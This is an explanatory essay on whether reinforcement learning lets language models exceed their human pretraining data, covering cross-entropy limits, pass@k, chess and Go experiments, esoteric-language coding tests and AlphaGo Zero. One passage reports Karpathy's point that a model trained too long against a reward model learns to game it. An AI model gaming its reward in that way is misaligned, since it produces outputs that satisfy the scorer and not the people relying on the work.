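# Can reinforcement learning take language models beyond the data they were pretrained on?

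## The claim and the terms it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token over a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Later, they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task and an algorithm changes the network to make rewarded attempts more likely. RL produced AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that play Go better than any person, years before anyone applied it at scale to the reasoning of language models. Most people first encountered that newer use in o1, which OpenAI released in preview in September 2024.

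A common forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, rests on a division of labour between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). In its strongest form, the argument is that a network trained to predict human text can at best match the distribution of that text, so it writes what a person would probably write, mistakes included. RL does not have this limit, because the reward depends on whether an answer works, not on whether anyone would have written it. Pretraining therefore supplies broad knowledge and a sensible starting point for search, and RL does the searching. Scaling up both would then produce a system that has the knowledge people have and can discover what they don't know.

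David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on RL, hold a version of this view. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict agents that "acquire superhuman capabilities by learning predominantly from experience", and they argue that imitating people will probably never produce such capabilities on its own. They go further than the forecast above, which keeps pretraining as half of the recipe, and expect human data to become a minor ingredient.

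### How developers train a model

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in the text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. Averaged over all the text, the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. If people finish a certain sentence wrongly 30% of the time, and nothing earlier in the text indicates when they will, the best possible predictor also finishes it wrongly 30% of the time. This is what people mean when they say that pretraining fits the distribution of human data.

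Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and isn't specifically trained to answer questions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical replies when the prompt contains no worked examples, but can solve hard problems when sampled enough times. Developers usually reduce these bad replies with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further next-token training, but on chosen example answers. Before SFT, some add a stage of training on selected or synthetic data, called mid-training.

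RL works differently because the model writes its own training material. Given a prompt, it generates one complete attempt, called a rollout, which may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning before the final answer. The rollout then receives a score, called the reward. In the simplest case, the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm adjusts the network to raise the average of r over all the prompts and all the rollouts the model would produce for them, and this average is defined without reference to human text.

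It is hard to find a good reward for training language models. For several years developers mostly used a reward model, a second network trained to predict which replies human raters would like. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called this "just a vibe check" in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted on his blog that August. Karpathy explained that a language model trained against a reward model for too long learns to game it. He added that nobody had yet convincingly shown real RL on a language model in an open domain and at scale, because tasks such as summarising an article have no equivalent of winning a game. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) avoids this problem by using only tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or code that must pass tests.

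The meaning of "base model" varies slightly between studies, and the results depend on it. In studies of RL it usually means the model as it was just before RL began, including any earlier fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues start from purely pretrained models for their mathematics experiments but from fine-tuned ones for code and images. The main comparison in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a small model already trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL. If RL adds little to such a model, part of the reason may be that the model had already benefited from that earlier RL.

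### The forecast in 2024

The alignment researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel made an early statement of the forecast in his *Shortform*, a running thread of brief notes on LessWrong, a web forum where many people debate AI timelines. About a year after the release of GPT-4, he wrote that he had long doubted that language models would become AGI through size alone, and that perhaps a single roadblock remained. Using Go as a test case, he said he would be surprised if a network trained repeatedly on human games from before 2014 came to play like AlphaZero, because its training would reward only resemblance to human play. One commenter disagreed, arguing that with far more human games of the same quality, it should take little compute to tune such a network into a superhuman player, since a large model holds the combined knowledge of all the players, which no single player has.

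When o1 came out, known on the forum by its codename Strawberry, Gietelink Oldenziel took it as confirmation that scaling pretraining would not by itself lead to AGI. He thought the obvious next step was "doing RL on long horizons and sparse data domains". A long horizon means that many steps pass before anyone can tell whether the work succeeded. A sparse data domain is one where people have written little that a model could imitate. The thread's conclusion was that superintelligence within two years was not out of the question. Superintelligence had not arrived when the two years ended in September 2026, but this is weaker evidence against the argument than against the date.

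Others read the release similarly. According to *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, o1 used no explicit search procedure. OpenAI had instead used RL to make the model better at searching within its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The post concluded that this removed "one of the last hard barriers to AGI". *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* added that human level is no longer a natural place for progress to slow once training rewards solving problems instead of mimicking people. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* drew a lesson more about companies than algorithms, taking o1 as a sign that the leading laboratories could change methods when an old one stopped producing gains.

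OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1, reported that the model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, placed among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad, and exceeded the accuracy of people with doctorates on a test of physics, biology and chemistry. It also reported that performance kept improving with more RL and with more time spent thinking. This was strong evidence that RL on a language model works. Karpathy had found such evidence missing a month earlier. But all three results came from short problems with checkable answers, in subjects for which the internet has many worked solutions. They were weak evidence about long horizons and almost no evidence about domains where data are sparse, the two properties that Gietelink Oldenziel had asked for.

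Commenters in the thread also objected to how he had framed the matter. One found it confusing to combine "LLMs will not scale to AGI" with "a single innovation is all that is needed for AGI", because the scenarios that fit both sounded, for many practical purposes, much like LLMs scaling to AGI. If the innovation is a training method applied to a language model, the practical forecast is nearly the same. The commenter also doubted that one innovation would be enough, since AlphaGo and GPT-4 had each needed several. Another participant questioned the division between next-token prediction and RL. Sequences of actions, observations and rewards are tokens too, so a developer can record them and add them to the pretraining data, and next-token prediction then does some of what RL does. This is a fair point, but a developer still has to generate the sequences, including any successful ones that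 no person would have written.

### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

The forecast is that RL reaches outside the distribution of human data. People use that phrase for at least three different things, and in much of the argument they answer a claim about one with evidence about another.

"Beyond the pretraining data" sometimes describes unfamiliar inputs. An example is a sorting exercise that any current model can solve in Python, posed instead in an obscure programming language whose syntax the model has hardly seen. Although the question is new, the model may only need to apply a method it already has.

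Sometimes it describes answers that the base model practically never gives, however ordinary the question. Wu and colleagues put about 3,400 standard benchmark questions to a small model before and after long RL training, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. On 48 of them the model succeeded only after the training. Nothing about the 48 questions was exotic, and plenty of people could answer them. What was new was that this model could. (On 175 others it succeeded only before the training, which is one reason why researchers still argue over whether RL mostly sharpens a model, that is, makes more frequent the answers it already gives sometimes.)

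And sometimes the phrase describes performance above that of the people who wrote the data, as when AlphaZero beats any human at Go.

Either of these can happen without the other. If each writer in a crowd can answer 60 of the 100 questions on an exam, but not the same 60, a model trained on everything they wrote might have at least a small chance of answering any given question correctly. RL could then turn each small chance into near certainty, and the model would score about 100, well above every writer, without producing an answer beyond the base model's reach. Conversely, the small model in the experiment by Wu and colleagues learned to give answers it had practically never given before, but remained far below a good student. So finding that a base model can already reach an answer, given enough attempts, does not rule out RL making a model superhuman, and a superhuman score does not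 show that RL found anything the base model lacked.

### Support, and the number of attempts

The sense that concerns answers needs a sharper definition, because nothing satisfies it if it is taken literally. The last layer of the network gives every token a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so no token or finite string of tokens gets a probability of exactly zero. A language model's mathematical support, the set of things to which it gives positive probability, therefore contains every proof and every program that fits in its output. Yue and colleagues concede a similar point, that even picking tokens at random would produce the correct reasoning given an astronomical number of tries.

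The probability of a single string is also a poor guide to whether a model can solve a problem. Suppose a solution is 1,000 tokens long and the model gives each token a 90% chance. The whole string then has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, but the model may still solve the problem on most tries, because there are a huge number of other ways to write the solution. Wu and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the correct responses to a question and ask whether the total exceeds a threshold, which in practice is set by a sampling budget. In this working sense, support is the set of answers that a model produces often enough for someone to find them within a feasible number of samples.

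Whether a model can reach a solution also depends on how one samples. Yue and colleagues used a common setting, drawing each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. This gives the discarded tokens a probability of zero, so the model cannot produce a solution that needs one of them, however many samples one draws.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

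pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 1%. Its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
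| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% | 34% |

Wu and colleagues tested models on a graph-colouring puzzle, in which the solver must colour points so that no two connected points have the same colour. The RL-trained model solved 96% of the questions on its first attempt, and the base model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts per question, both solved 100%. By the working definition, all of those answers were within the base model's support, and RL made them about eight times as frequent.

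The measure's formula holds for a single problem, but a benchmark score averages over many, and the average can behave differently. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems per attempt, while another always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the first model is expected to score 1% and the second 50%. With 256 attempts, the first model's expected score rises to about 92%, while the second's stays at 50%. Yue and colleagues found that the score curves for models before and after RL cross in this way.

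A model that solves a problem in 1.2% of attempts will still fail 256 times in a row about one time in twenty, so a run of failures doesn't prove that the model can't solve the problem. "Outside the support" therefore always means that no correct answer appeared in the number of samples drawn.

A model can also get a problem right by luck if it has enough attempts. Answers on the AIME, the American olympiad qualifier that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, and 1,024 guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind some of the rare successes by hand, and put more trust in results on code, where a guess almost never passes the tests.

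### What the forecast needs

The forecast needs three things to be true.

1. RL finds answers that the base model practically never gives. Making existing answers more frequent can be worth a great deal, and can even yield superhuman scores, but it runs out once the model reliably gives the best answer already within its reach.
2. The gains carry over to other kinds of task. Verifiable rewards exist for mathematics, code and games. They don't exist, or come slowly and at great cost, for running a company or choosing a research question, and a general system has to do such things too.
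3. Scaling stays affordable. More RL has to keep buying more capability at a price that somebody will pay.

Success on one of these does not guarantee the others. AlphaZero found moves that nobody had taught it, but its skill at Go was of no use for anything else. A model could also apply good habits, such as checking its work, in every subject without finding any new answers.

Discovery is hard to separate from compute. RL can reinforce only what appears in a rollout, and an answer with probability p takes on average 1/p rollouts to appear once. If p is one in 10,000 and each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, the first success takes about 100 million tokens on average. A larger compute budget therefore widens the support in the working sense, so whether RL can get beyond the base model depends partly on the budget. Each rollout also provides little information, since a pass-or-fail reward carries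 at most one bit however long the rollout is. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that the longest chains of reasoning, which the strongest capabilities require, yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

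## What pretraining on text can do beyond its data

The first half of the forecast is that pretraining alone leaves a model at the level of the people who wrote its data. The mathematics behind this claim is sound, but people disagree about how much follows from it.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Let p(y | x) be the frequency with which token y follows context x in the data, and q(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that token. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average penalty over all the text:

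L(q) = − Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y | x) log q(y | x).

A little algebra splits this into two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + Σₓ p(x) KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x)).

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains however good the predictor is. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest only when q = p, meaning the model reproduces the conditional distribution of the data exactly.

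Pretraining also teaches a model to match how often people make mistakes. If people finish a sentence wrongly 30% of the time, a model that gives the wrong ending a probability of 30% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that has worked out the right ending and gives the wrong one only 1% has an average penalty of 1.39, more than twice as much, so training pushes it back towards 30%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about what this means for performance in *Transcendence*. They assume that k experts produce the data and that each is equally likely to have answered any question. A model that predicts this data perfectly then samples its answers from the average of the experts' distributions. Expected score is an average over answers, weighted by their probabilities, so the model's expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores. If three experts would get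 50%, 60% and 70% on an exam, the model would get 60% on average. For any set of experts and any exam, its expected score can't exceed the best expert's.

The theorem assumes that all the authors are equally likely to write about everything, and that the model draws its answers from q without changing it. Either assumption may fail for real language models.

### Pooling what different people know

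People mostly write about subjects they know. Suppose one author answers 90% of chemistry questions and 20% of history questions correctly, and another does the reverse. On an exam that is half chemistry and half history, each gets 55%. If each has written only about their own subject, a perfect predictor of their combined writing gets 90% on the exam, without any reward or change to how it samples. Zhang and colleagues mention that unequal weighting of the experts might allow this, but leave the analysis for later work.

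The commenter who disputed Gietelink Oldenziel's Go example suggested a stronger kind of pooling. Gietelink Oldenziel had objected that a next-token predictor trained on human games from before 2014 would learn to simulate players rated only up to about 2,800, the highest rating in those games, while AlphaZero is rated above 3,200. The commenter replied that a model is better thought of as a repository of features than as a token predictor, and that a little tuning might let it use the players' combined knowledge more fully than any one of them could.

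Gietelink Oldenziel had also pointed out that cavemen had no internet to learn from, and their descendants created it. The commenter replied that prehistoric people spent roughly 100,000 years without developing civilisation, possibly because they lacked general cognitive skills that later generations worked out and passed on. Those skills are now in the text, and a model that can draw on all of them might go a long way by applying them to new problems, without needing to invent others.

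This is a plausible account of why a language model can be useful in research, but it isn't quite a defense of pretraining alone, because the commenter assumes a tuning step afterward and claims only that this step takes few resources. The Go case is also hypothetical, because it requires far more human games than people have played.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) lists several other possible routes, including tacit knowledge. People make many judgements they can't explain. A network that predicts those judgements accurately must contain the knowledge behind them in some form, and engineers might then use it in ways the people themselves cannot. A model might also start from different assumptions than the people who recorded the data and find a pattern they missed, such as a cycle in old astronomical observations. The essay found little evidence at the time that any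 of this had produced superhuman performance. Part of the difficulty is that many benchmarks use human labels as the right answers, so a model can't outscore people on them.

### Averaging out mistakes

We can drop the second assumption, that the model samples from q unchanged. Developers routinely sample at a temperature τ below 1, which means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among four different mistakes, 15% each. The model plays the best move 40% of the time at τ = 1, 64% of the time at τ = 0.5, and almost always at τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players in which the most common move wins. This helps when their mistakes differ, but if 60% of them make the same mistake, a low temperature makes that mistake nearly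 certain.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained transformers, the standard type of network behind language models, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Each model had 50 million parameters, and the training games came from a collection of about one billion played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. The models were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and others with caps of 1,300 and 1,500. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong open-source chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

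At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500. The weaker of the two gained almost 500 points. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95% of the available points in a match. The improvement came from relatively few positions. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from one player to the next.

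The model with a cap of 1,500 did not exceed it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, arguing that a player rated 1,000 may be roughly a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500 player does not relate to a 2,000 player in the same way. In common positions, they found that moves varied less in the data with higher caps. Their measure covered only openings and endgames, since most positions in the middle of a game occur once in the dataset. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size could not play better than about 1,500 without seeing the board. In either case, the gain shrank as the players got better and was gone well before the level of a strong amateur. This is a poor basis for expecting a model trained on professional Go games to gain the 400 points or more that separated people from AlphaZero.

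The same researchers found that lower temperatures also improved the answers of ordinary language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on a reading-comprehension test. They describe the effect as removing errors, and they offer no evidence that it lets a model produce solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

A model can play much stronger chess without search if it has a stronger teacher. Another group trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters by supervised learning to predict how good each chess move is. The largest reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, without looking ahead. But the training targets came from a chess engine that was already far better than any person. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn from superhuman play when that play is already in its training data.

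### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Averaging and pooling both treat the data as a record of people answering questions, but a lot of text isn't that. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) describes a hypothetical web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page is easy to write, because whoever makes it can pick the primes and multiply them. But the product comes first on the page, so a model has to factor it to predict the next tokens, and factoring is extremely hard for large numbers. The conditional distribution p(y | x) gives the correct factors y a probability of one given the product x, even though nobody could find them from the product alone.

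Similarly, to predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to work out from the description of the method what the scientists learned by running the experiment. News reports describe events that nobody foresaw. Even ordinary conversation is harder to predict than to produce, since a person can say whatever comes to mind and the model has to predict what that will be. The loss therefore keeps rewarding better prediction far past the ability of any author. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, uses the same point against the claim that a model can't surpass the smartest writers in its data.

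Most people who replied to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted this much, but they objected to Yudkowsky's further claim that predicting text is harder than being a human. One critic argued that the comparison is invalid because the tasks people face have no upper limit either, since a person can always get better at predicting what they will see next. Another reviewer thought that by 2024 the question no longer mattered in practice, because developers had stopped training their models on human text alone.

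A more serious limit is that a model may not learn an ability even if the loss rewards it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models will obviously not learn to factor large numbers. We can infer little from the minimum of the loss about how close a network of a given size will get to it, and a network has a limited number of layers with which to compute each token.

Even when a model acquires knowledge that the people who wrote its training data lacked, it won't necessarily show it. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors they will make. If she plays that person, she makes the errors, although she could have avoided them. Similarly, a pretrained model that could give a better answer than any likely author will still continue a typical forum post the way a typical forum user would. It needs a prompt, fine-tuning or RL to give its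 best answer. This leaves the forecast's division of labour mostly intact, but part of RL's role would be to bring out abilities that prediction had already created, which takes far less search than creating them.

### Whether a model can continue someone else's improvement

Pretraining data contain many traces of people getting better over time, such as drafts, corrections and the history of science. A model that learned this pattern of improvement might continue it beyond the latest work in its data.

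Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who doubts that language models will scale to AGI, put this in terms of chess in a discussion on LessWrong. In his example, developers train AlphaZero by self-play until its rating is 2,500, about grandmaster level, and then stop. They give a transformer a full record of that training, with as many snapshots of AlphaZero as they like, and let it extrapolate with no weight updates or self-play. Byrnes was confident that the transformer could not reach 3,500, a rating at which a player would take about 99.7% of the points against one rated 2,500. He agreed that copying a snapshot of AlphaZero is easy, as the 270-million-parameter chess model illustrates, but he thought it was hard to copy the process that turns a 2,500 player into a 3,500 player.

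The pseudonymous essayist gwern thought Byrnes overestimated how hard it is to put search inside a network. Tree search is an algorithm, and a model can write out an algorithm's steps as text. In Go, a position with an estimated value for each point takes a few hundred tokens, so a context window (the text a model can take into account at once) of 200,000 tokens holds at least 200 positions. The model could list its 14 most promising moves, imagine the 14 best replies to each, and use what it found to correct its estimate of the original position. It would then learn from the corrected estimate and repeat the cycle indefinitely.

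Byrnes replied that he didn't particularly disagree. Gwern's scheme didn't contradict the original claim, because the model in it trains on its own output as it goes, which changes the weights, and the claim had ruled that out. The researcher whose alignment proposal had started the discussion also called the claim "certainly false", though he later said that a future imitation learner could do it if it had the same simulator as AlphaZero and played about as many games. So nobody was defending the strict claim for the systems of the time. The remaining disagreement was over whether better imitation methods would eventually change that.

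Byrnes gave his fullest reasons in a later exchange on the same forum. A transformer with D layers performs D successive steps of computation on each pass, however long its context is. One participant inferred that a single pass can carry out at most on the order of D steps of gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights by which networks learn. A real learning process takes thousands or millions of steps. One reply is that a model can write down intermediate conclusions and read them back, so T tokens of output allow up to T × D steps. Byrnes answered by imagining a model that has a linear algebra textbook in its context window but no linear algebra in its training data. The book's ideas build on one another, and he argued that the same unchanged weights must make sense of all of them from scratch on every pass. Adding the model's own notes only makes the textbook longer. A student's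 brain, by contrast, changes over several weeks until she can understand the sentences.

His opponent in that exchange conceded that current models are bad at this and that pretraining might not produce the necessary circuitry, but argued that RL could reward a model for writing explanations that its own early layers can use quickly. The opponent also argued that automating AI research might not require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra.

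Another participant cited an experiment where a transformer, trained only on the learning histories of an RL agent, seemed to improve faster than the agent did. Byrnes objected that the transformer had probably also seen the later and better part of those histories. Someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game's final boss, and then beats it in two, has learned how to beat the boss but not how to learn. The participant agreed that he had misread the graph. Byrnes said a better test would instead cut off the training data well before the agent stops improving and check whether the transformer surpasses the agent's performance at the cutoff. This experiment would cost little, and a positive result would be strong evidence against his view.

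The evidence here is thin and consists mostly of thought experiments. They do support one part of the forecast: prediction with fixed weights is an unlikely way to keep improving past the end of the record, and a process that learns from results is a much better candidate. RL is the best-known process of this kind, but Byrnes's argument doesn't require the process to be RL on a language model.

### Obscure programming languages

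A more modest way for a model to go beyond its data is to answer a familiar question in an unfamiliar form. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* by giving language models simple exercises in two programming languages, Brainfuck and Befunge. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move a pointer along a tape of numbers and change them. A Befunge program is a two-dimensional grid, and execution can move across it in four directions. Both languages can express any algorithm that Python can, but little code in either appears in pretraining data. The prompt contained the complete rules of the language and examples with explanations.

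The six models averaged about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. The table compares GPT-4o, which predates OpenAI's reasoning models, with o1.

| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: print a two-letter word (10 examples in the prompt) | 13% | 65% |
| Brainfuck: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| Brainfuck: sort five elements | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word (10 examples in the prompt) | 100% | 93% |
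| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorial | 0% | 0% |

Han and colleagues describe o1 as far better than the other models and suggest that its extensive RL is the likely reason. But o1 had a large lead on only two of the three Brainfuck tasks and no advantage in Befunge, so the results only partly support the idea that RL helps a model apply its skills to unfamiliar tasks.

Han and colleagues blame the failures on next-token prediction. If the training text contains "3 × 4 = 12", a model can lower its loss by memorising the answer or picking up superficial patterns. If the text contains "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12", the model is more likely to learn to multiply, but people rarely write out their reasoning like this. Memorisation and superficial patterns would also explain why many models, when asked for Python code that counts list positions from one, write code that counts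 from zero, as Python normally does. Han and colleagues suspect that pretraining leaves a model in a local minimum, a state that small changes can't improve although a better one exists, and that later RL can't easily get it out.

Their remedy is to put reward into pretraining, so that the model learns to solve problems step by step from the beginning. They cite AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and surpassed its predecessor AlphaGo, which had started from human games. They also compared two agents on a 9×9 Go board, one that learned from reward alone and one that first imitated games by the top 100 players, and concluded that imitation can restrict what later RL explores.

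Han and colleagues recognize that the main obstacle to moving from Go to language is the number of possible outputs. A 9×9 board offers at most 81 places to play, while a language model chooses among roughly 40,000 tokens at every step. That makes about 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token answers, and a model that starts from random weights would almost never find one worth rewarding. They therefore propose starting with synthetic tasks that use a small set of tokens and enlarging the set gradually as the model learns. They would also separate reasoning from knowledge, with a reasoning network that sees only a short stretch of text and looks up facts in an external memory. The Go comparison doesn't test whether this proposal would work for language.

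A year later the models still seemed to struggle. Sharma and Chopra built a larger test, *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), with 80 problems in each of five obscure languages. Among five leading models, the best score from prompting was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 on Befunge-98, compared with 100% on the same problems in Python. Worked examples in the prompt gave no statistically significant improvement. Sharma and Chopra concluded that such examples mainly activate what a model learned in training rather than teach it anything new.

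Within three months, the same model had little difficulty with the same problems. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), by Sharma and Chopra with Thorat, tested six models in a coding environment with files, a command line and the ability to run programs. The study used only four of the five languages because the fifth's interpreter was too slow. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports average solve rates of 99.7% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 11.3% for the weakest model, Kimi K2.5. The agents' scores had differed by at most 6.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software repairs.

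The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge code instead of writing it directly. They ran that code and corrected the Python until the output was right. When the researchers forbade this, scores fell by as much as 63 points. A leak of the problems into the training data can't explain the jump from March to June, because GPT-5.4 took both tests. It did better in June because of what it could do while working. It turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one by doing most of the reasoning in Python, which it had seen in enormous quantities.

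The agents succeeded without reward-based pretraining, which weakens the case for it. But their success doesn't show that pretraining alone is enough, because developers had trained these models extensively with RL and the study did not test the base models. The agents also may not have learned Brainfuck deeply, since the best of them built something close to a compiler and so had less need to write Brainfuck by hand.

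## How Go and chess programs went beyond human play

Board games are the clearest case of reinforcement learning going beyond human data. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The first player can choose among 361 points, a game often lasts more than 250 moves, and the result may stay in doubt until late, so no computer can check every continuation.

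DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's networks to predict the moves of expert human players, then improved it with RL. It trained a second network to predict the winner of games the program played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to search ahead. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became the standard example of a machine going beyond human play. It placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever have played at that stage, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. According to DeepMind, the program estimated the chance of a person choosing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo went on to win the game. Under the working definition of support, a good imitator of human players could also have played move 37, though rarely. But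 it would have played many bad moves just as rarely. AlphaGo's search could distinguish the good move from the bad ones, which imitation alone can't do.

### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* in October 2017. The program started with random weights and used no human games, only the rules of Go.

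AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network. Given a board position s, it outputs a probability p for each possible move and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win, where 1 means a certain win for the player about to move.

The network's first guess at a move is fast but often poor, so before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each pass through the tree, called a simulation, starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

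Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average result found so far after that move, and P(s, a) is the network's probability for it. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that have a high P(s, a) and that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network estimates who is winning, and the search includes that estimate in the average for every move that led to the position.

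Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 1%. It values positions after A at about +0.1, c is 1, and we ignore all other moves. The search spends about its first 200 simulations on A before the second term for B grows large enough for the search to try B. If the network values the position after B at +0.5 and deeper simulations give similar values, B gets almost all the remaining simulations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, so B would end up with about 1,400.

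The program turns these counts into a new set of move probabilities, π. Move B's probability rises from 1% before the search to about 87% after it.

In the same example, the search would not try a move with a probability of one in 10,000 until after about a million simulations, or about 50,000 with a larger c of 5. It would therefore rarely try moves that the network considers very unlikely. During training, the program mixes random noise into the probabilities for the current position, with a weight of 25%, so that any move may be tried.

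The program plays both sides of the game in this way until it ends, and the rules determine the winner. Each position then becomes a training example made up of the position s, the search's probabilities π, and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Gradient descent changes the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + k‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second is the same cross-entropy penalty that language models minimise in pretraining, except that the target comes from the search rather than from a person. The third, with a small constant k, keeps the weights from growing too large.

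After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best network and replaces it if the new one wins more than 55% of them. The better network then generates the next 25,000 games. In the example, that network would now favour B from the start, and the search could use its 1,600 simulations to look for something even better.

Silver and colleagues call the search a "powerful policy improvement operator", where a policy is a rule for choosing moves. But the search is not guaranteed to improve the policy. The robotics researcher Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, explained why in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* (2026). The search averages the network's own estimates of who is winning, so if those are wrong, it can recommend worse moves than the network would choose alone. A network with random weights starts with useless estimates, but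 even random games have winners, and the network can learn from those results. It can learn first to judge positions near the end, where little remains to be decided, and the search then uses those judgements to evaluate earlier positions.

### Self-play against human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, using games from an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training. But the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours. This fits the forecast that RL should be able to produce a program that plays better Go even though it is worse at predicting human moves.

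According to the paper's main text, the human-trained network was better at predicting who won the professional games, but the paper's data show a smaller error for the self-play network, 0.177 against 0.207.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, then played in a tournament with five seconds per move.

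| Program | Source of training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | Self-play | 3,055 |

The use of human data explains only part of these differences. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 rating points when they trained both types on identical games, and that merging the separate policy and value networks into one added roughly another 600. These changes could account for much of the difference in strength between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

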